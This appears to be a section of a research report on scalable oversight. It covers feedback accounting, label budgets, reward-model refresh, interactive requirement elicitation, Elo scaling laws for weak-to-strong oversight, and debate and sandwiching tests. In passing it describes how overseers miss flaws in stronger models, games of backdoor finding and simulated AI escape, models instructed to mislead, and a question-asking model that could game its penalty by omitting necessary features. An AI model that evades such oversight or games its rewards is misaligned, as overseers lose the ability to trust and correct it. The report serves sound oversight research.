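When feedback starts to help a model less, an overseer can check the model's answers more carefully, comment on fewer of them, train the model to use comments better, or move to harder tasks. The accounting identity from the start of the report helps the overseer choose, because it shows which rate is limiting the benefit.

### Worked numbers for three models

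The table applies the identity to a weak, a middling and a strong model, using illustrative rates. In each case, the overseer objects to 5% of right answers (f = 0.05), and the model abandons half of the answers it has to defend (w = 0.5).

| Model | Error rate e | Detection d | Uptake u | Errors repaired (points) | Right answers spoiled (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
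| Weak | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 27.00 | 1.00 | +26.00 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 19.20 | 1.75 | +17.45 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 2.38 | −0.95 |

The strong model makes good use of corrections, but the overseer finds only 30% of its errors. Since the model already gets 19 of every 20 answers right, the overseer also has far more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Feedback lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to about 94%.

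The next table shows the change in accuracy after one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +26.0 | +17.5 | −1.0 |
| The model repairs every error the overseer finds (u = 1) | +53.0 | +22.3 | −0.9 |
| The overseer finds every error (d = 1) | +29.0 | +22.3 | +2.4 |
| The overseer makes no false corrections (f = 0) | +27.0 | +19.2 | +1.4 |

The weak model would benefit most from clearer feedback or training in how to use it. Neither would make feedback help the strong model, which benefits only if the overseer finds more than half of its errors, objects to fewer than 3% of its right answers, or reviews tasks where the model errs more than about 8% of the time.

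These improvements can conflict, because an overseer who looks harder for faults may also object to more right answers. If detection doubled to 60% but false corrections doubled to 10%, the strong model would lose 1.9 points instead of 1.0. Requiring evidence for each objection, such as a failing test or a quoted sentence, could reduce this loss.

The overseer could also review only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a filter selects a fifth of the strong model's answers, and these contain 60% of its errors. The error rate among them is 15%, so feedback now raises overall accuracy by about 0.4 points and takes a fifth of the time needed to review every answer.

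When some errors matter more than others, accuracy is the wrong target. At the strong model's original rates, feedback is worthwhile if the benefit of repairing an error is at least 1.7 times the harm of spoiling a right answer. A security review may easily meet this condition, since an unnecessary fix often does little harm compared with a missed vulnerability.

### Oversight as a problem of quantity

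The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that the more central problem for scalable oversight is a model that takes many actions, when people could understand any one of them given enough time but don't have that much time for every action. Discussions of scalable oversight often focus instead on actions too subtle for any person to understand. For the problem Shlegeris describes, good oversight methods would give better judgments for the same amount of human time.

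The time available per action therefore matters. Suppose a team has 500 hours to review 10,000 code changes, of which 5% contain a serious flaw. If the reviewers spend three minutes on each change and catch 10% of the flaws, they find 50. If they spend an hour on each of 500 random changes and catch 80% of the flaws in them, they find only 20. Careful review finds more flaws if they can select changes with a flaw rate above 12.5%.

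Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgments a budget can buy, from latency, the time each judgment takes to arrive. Hiring more reviewers can increase throughput without making any single review faster. Slow reviews can leave an agent waiting for permission to act, and they make feedback less useful for training a model that has already changed.

He suggests that more capable models might learn from fewer examples, in which case developers should buy fewer but much more expensive labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. They priced correct labels at $1 each and labels from a small model at $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

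| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, it was better to buy cheap labels because the few correct ones it could buy weren't enough to train the model adequately. With a large budget, buying only correct labels worked best. In between, a mixture worked better than either alone. With a budget of $257, about half the money went to cheap labels.

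Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, about the smallest training set OpenAI's service allows. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since GPT-4o mini was also trained differently. The tasks mostly required knowledge the models already had, so they don't show how many labels a large model needs to learn something new.

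Choosing which cases to label helped only a little. Asking for correct labels on cases where the model was uncertain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget but made no difference at the other budgets in the table. In other experiments, models were sometimes confidently wrong, so an expert should reserve some time for cases chosen at random.

### The form of feedback

No experiment has compared every form of feedback at every level of capability. The table combines results from the earlier experiments, and its recommendations are starting points for tests on a particular task.

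| Test result | Feedback to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails nearly every attempt | A missing fact, a partial solution or a short demonstration | The model depends on the help or copies an unfamiliar style |
| It often fails, but succeeds after comments | Explanations of its own mistakes from an expert who has the answer | The expert spends many rounds on a few problems |
| It repeats mistakes after correct comments | Training in the use of feedback, or in the missing skill | The model also becomes more willing to accept false objections |
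| It rarely fails | Reliable verdicts, new facts and stated preferences | The expert spoils right answers |

These levels apply to a task, so the same model may need a demonstration in one subject and only a verdict in another.

When training a model, developers also have to divide their annotation budget between demonstrations and judgments of the model's attempts. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, compared five ways of dividing it, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations. They trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness.

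The exact division usually mattered little. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, divisions covering 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best on most tasks. Divisions that worked well for small models also tended to work for larger ones, so a developer can try several on a small model before paying for a large run.

The range of good divisions usually widened as models grew. Wang and colleagues give a possible reason, which is that a 10% tolerance allows a loss of four points from a best score of 40 but eight points from a best score of 80. The widening therefore does not prove that the form of feedback matters less for larger models. They also assumed in the main analysis that every example costs the same, although an expert usually needs longer to write a demonstration than to judge an answer.

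### When to use and refresh a reward model

A reward model is worth building when training needs more scores than an expert can provide and no program can check the answers. For a few dozen outputs, the expert can give feedback directly. For math problems with known answers, a program can check outputs more cheaply and reliably than an expert or a reward model.

In Ye and Benton's short-story experiments, direct training would have taken a human expert about 16,700 hours. Given the reported savings, fine-tuning the reward model on expert assessments would take about 830 hours to recover 80% of the gap and about 5,600 to recover all of it. The last fifth of the improvement would take nearly six times as many hours as the first four-fifths, so a developer may prefer to stop early and use the remaining time for another task.

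The developer should refresh the reward model when over-optimisation begins. Checking 100 new outputs each time, as Ye and Benton did, would take a person about 17 hours and can still miss a slow decline. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the average scores of two samples of 100 has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a drop of less than about four points could easily be chance.

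Comparing each sample only with the previous one would let several small drops add up unnoticed. It is safer to compare new outputs with those from the best earlier version and to have the expert score both sets without knowing which is which.

The reward model also needs to be checked against an expert before a new learner starts training, even if it worked well for the previous one. If the reward model and the expert disagree much more than two experts would, the reward model needs more assessments or a stronger base model.

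### Small decisions for non-experts

People can also give feedback before the model starts work, when they know what they want but can't judge the technical result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies this approach to website design. Zhou, Xi and colleagues divide a request into a tree of small decisions:

1. The model turns a request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", into a tree of topics.
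2. At each end point of the tree, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining topics.
4. After the last topic, it writes a requirements document for the website.

The test had 37 cases based on real websites. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user and had a description of the desired website that the designing model could not see. The table gives the percentage of desired features that appeared in the final document, as judged by another model.

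| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation. The relative gain over Gemini's coding tool is 19%. For Claude, the method added only 2.1 points to the coding tool's score.

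Most of the improvement seems to come from carrying earlier answers forward. In a separate comparison on the website's core functions, GPT-5 scored 57.6% with ordinary conversation and 62.3% when it asked closed questions. The score rose to 74.0% when a smaller model also updated the tree, and to 76.4% when GPT-5 did so. In the main results, however, ordinary conversation scored 67.6% on the same functions, and the improvement would be much smaller if measured from that score.

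The advantage was also much smaller when people judged the finished websites. The conversation raised scores from 33.8% to 65.6% with a model judge, but only from 45.3% to 52.0% with human judges. The human judges assessed only websites that worked, so the two comparisons may not cover the same cases. The only test with a real user involved one person and ten cases, in which the documents improved as the conversation continued.

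Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it when users answered "don't care". This raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards for the quality of the document raised it to 55.9%. A reliable evaluation of the result therefore helped more than users' reactions did. A model could also avoid the penalty by asking about appealing features and leaving out dull but necessary ones, such as data backups.

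This method works better for learning what users prefer than for finding hidden technical faults. A shop owner can say whether customers should be able to pay on delivery, but their approval doesn't show that the payment code is secure. An early misunderstanding can also affect every later question, so the user should see a summary and be able to change it.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for programmers. People would approve the main decisions and the requirements that code must meet, and automated checks would compare each change with those decisions and requirements. It also argues that predicting a decision's consequences better than people do does not entitle a model to make that decision. People may therefore still need to state what they want even after their comments stop improving the model's accuracy.

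### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or its stronger opponent wins. Each player has an Elo score, a rating devised for chess, and the difference between the two scores gives the chance of winning:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's Elo − overseer's Elo) / 400))

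Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Every model has a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It also has two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The theory relates skill at a game to general ability by a line between two plateaus. Below a lower threshold, a model can't play the game, so small increases in general ability make no difference. Above an upper threshold, it already plays as well as possible. Between the thresholds:

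game Elo = lowest game Elo + slope × (general Elo − lower threshold)

To fit these curves, Engels and colleagues had models play one another in both roles. They chose the game scores that best predicted the observed win rates, using cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. They then compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and a line with both. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) selected the shape:

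AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × log(likelihood of the data)

A lower value is better, so an extra plateau has to improve the fit enough to justify another parameter. In a simple counting game, the results showed both plateaus and the rising line between them.

### Nested oversight

If the gap between an overseer and a model is too large, other models could fill it. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

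Suppose the final model is 800 general Elo points above the first overseer. Suppose also that each side's game Elo rises one point for every point of general Elo, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when general ability is equal. With n equal steps, the overseer's lead at each step is 400 − 800/n.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
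|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps to the chain makes each comparison easier but creates more chances to fail. Four steps work best here, although the chain still fails two times out of three. For a four-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that every supervised model becomes trustworthy after a successful step and that failures are independent. If one model misses a flaw in the model it supervises, that model may pass the flaw on. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a related "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which the argument for one system's safety relies on another system that also needs a safety argument.

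### The debate result and its extrapolation

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge chose between them. The judge was the overseer, and the debaters were its opponents. The main results used 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

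Extending the fitted lines to a gap of 400 general Elo points gives nested oversight a predicted success rate of 51.7% in one game. The predicted rates for the other games are 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

A debate judge choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time. The debate result is 1.7 percentage points above that, or 3.4% of the distance from chance to certainty. Random players almost never win the other games, so comparing the raw percentages makes debate look much better than the others and safer than it is.

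Nesting may not improve debate. If the debaters' line is exactly flat, the first judge's opponent is as hard to beat with a small step as with one large step. Further steps then only add chances to fail, so one step is best at every gap. A 51.7% success rate for one step corresponds to a lead of only 12 game Elo points for the judge.

The models in the experiment had general Elo scores from 1,103 to 1,377, so they were at most 274 points apart. In Chatbot Arena, people would prefer the stronger model in about 83% of comparisons at that gap, and in 91% at a gap of 400. The prediction therefore assumes that the lines continue beyond the data and that neither side plateaus.

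The data are too limited to distinguish 51.7% from chance with much confidence. For one judge and one pair of debaters, 20 questions give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Combining many pairings reduces this noise only partly, because they all used the same questions. Judges also improved with general ability on two other question sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither side improved much.

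A direct test of the extrapolation would be to fit the lines without the strongest models and then predict those models' results. Repeating this with models released after the study would test it over a wider range. Including people as judges would also help, since nested oversight would probably begin with people, and they have no Elo score in Chatbot Arena.

The fitted slopes are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting safety. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer over an equally capable opponent and on which overseers improve faster than their opponents. A developer could give overseers more information or require the stronger model to show evidence, then measure whether the overseers' advantage grows with capability.

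### Measuring the benefit again

A new model can change all five rates in the identity, so results from its predecessor may no longer apply. A developer can measure them separately:

1. Collect current tasks and a fixed set from earlier tests, and establish the right answers by a slower, more reliable method than the overseer will use.
2. Have the model answer and retry without feedback. The final error rate is e.
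3. Have the overseer review the retried answers without seeing the right ones. This gives d and f.
4. Give the model correct objections to its wrong answers, and the overseer's mistaken objections to its right ones. This gives u and w.
5. Run the full process and compare its accuracy with the unaided retry.

A fixed set of tasks shows how the model has changed, but it could make an expert look unnecessary just because the tasks have become too easy. Current tasks are also needed to show whether feedback still helps with the work people give the model.

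Strong models require much larger tests. In the worked example, 100 tasks would be enough to detect the weak model's 26-point gain, but detecting the strong model's loss of about one point would take nearly 1,700. It would also take about 2,000 of the strong model's answers to find 100 errors, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about nine points.

Planted errors can make the test cheaper, but they may be easier to notice than errors the model makes on its own, so the developer should include both kinds.

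When a test covers many kinds of task, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, offer a rule for distributing human labels:

number of labels ∝ √(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

The remaining variance measures how much human answers differ after an AI prediction has explained as much as it can. A task's estimation error is proportional to this variance divided by the number of labels, so each further label helps less. For the last dollar to be equally useful on every task, the number of labels should grow with the square root of a task's importance. If one task is four times as important as another but otherwise the same, it should get twice as many labels.

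In a real survey with 68 questions, the remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the hardest should therefore get about 3.2 times as many labels as the easiest. Ye and colleagues' method, which learns these differences as labels arrive, matched the accuracy of equal allocation with at most 4.5% fewer labels, compared with up to 22.7% fewer in simulated data. So equal allocation is reasonable unless tasks differ greatly in difficulty, importance or cost. The rule is for estimating averages, such as a model's error rate, and doesn't identify which answers an expert can repair.

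An organisation may need just as much oversight even when each review brings less benefit, because a better model may make fewer mistakes but take more actions, with more serious consequences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight an AI research process needs and the oversight it gets. An organisation with enough experts can still have a gap if it skips reviews to save time. Test results should therefore appear alongside the number of important actions and the share that people review.

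### Why sandwiching tests expire

A sandwiching test, as Bowman and colleagues designed it, works only while the experts are better than the model. Once the model passes them, their answers are no longer a reliable measure of success.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of two-option questions and an expert on 90%, and their errors are independent. They would agree on 86% of the questions, so grading the model against the expert's answers would make it look only 86% accurate. The expert would be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements. An oversight method that made the model copy the expert's answers would raise its measured accuracy while lowering its actual accuracy from 95% to 90%.

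Researchers can keep a test useful for longer by giving experts more time, using problems with objective answers, or waiting for real outcomes. They can also switch to harder problems, which works until models surpass the experts on those problems. When experts are too slow or unreliable to provide an answer key, the test no longer shows whether non-experts supervised the model well.

Samuel Bowman, the first author of the 2022 sandwiching study, has suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker or restricted model takes the non-expert's place. For example, a model that can read only short passages could question another model that has read a whole book. The researchers know the answer and can make the weaker model's task harder by letting it read less.

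Using models in place of people makes experiments much faster, since recruiting people and collecting enough of their judgments can take weeks, while a model can run the same procedure in hours. Researchers can test many procedures on models and only the most promising ones with people. They can also repeat the sandwiching setup with stronger models if they still have a reliable way to check the answers.

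The experiment needs to give the weaker model a reason to do more than defer to the stronger one. If both models have the goal of answering correctly and differ only in ability, the weaker one can do best by accepting whatever the stronger one says. Researchers can prevent this by instructing the stronger model to mislead in some cases, or by giving the weaker model a goal that the stronger one can't see. The website experiment used a hidden goal, since only the simulated user had access to the list of features the finished site should have.

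Instructing a model to mislead may produce cruder deception than training would. A weaker model also can't reproduce how people respond to fatigue, time pressure or a persuasive explanation, and it may make the same mistakes as the stronger model where a person would notice them. Even in the website experiment, where answers were choices or rankings, the simulated user agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time.

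Average agreement of this kind doesn't show that an oversight method will work for people. Researchers could check this better by testing several methods with both models and a small group of people, then comparing which methods helped each group and which errors each group missed. If the results differed, researchers could still use the simulation to find software problems or confusing instructions, but they would need results from people to choose the method.
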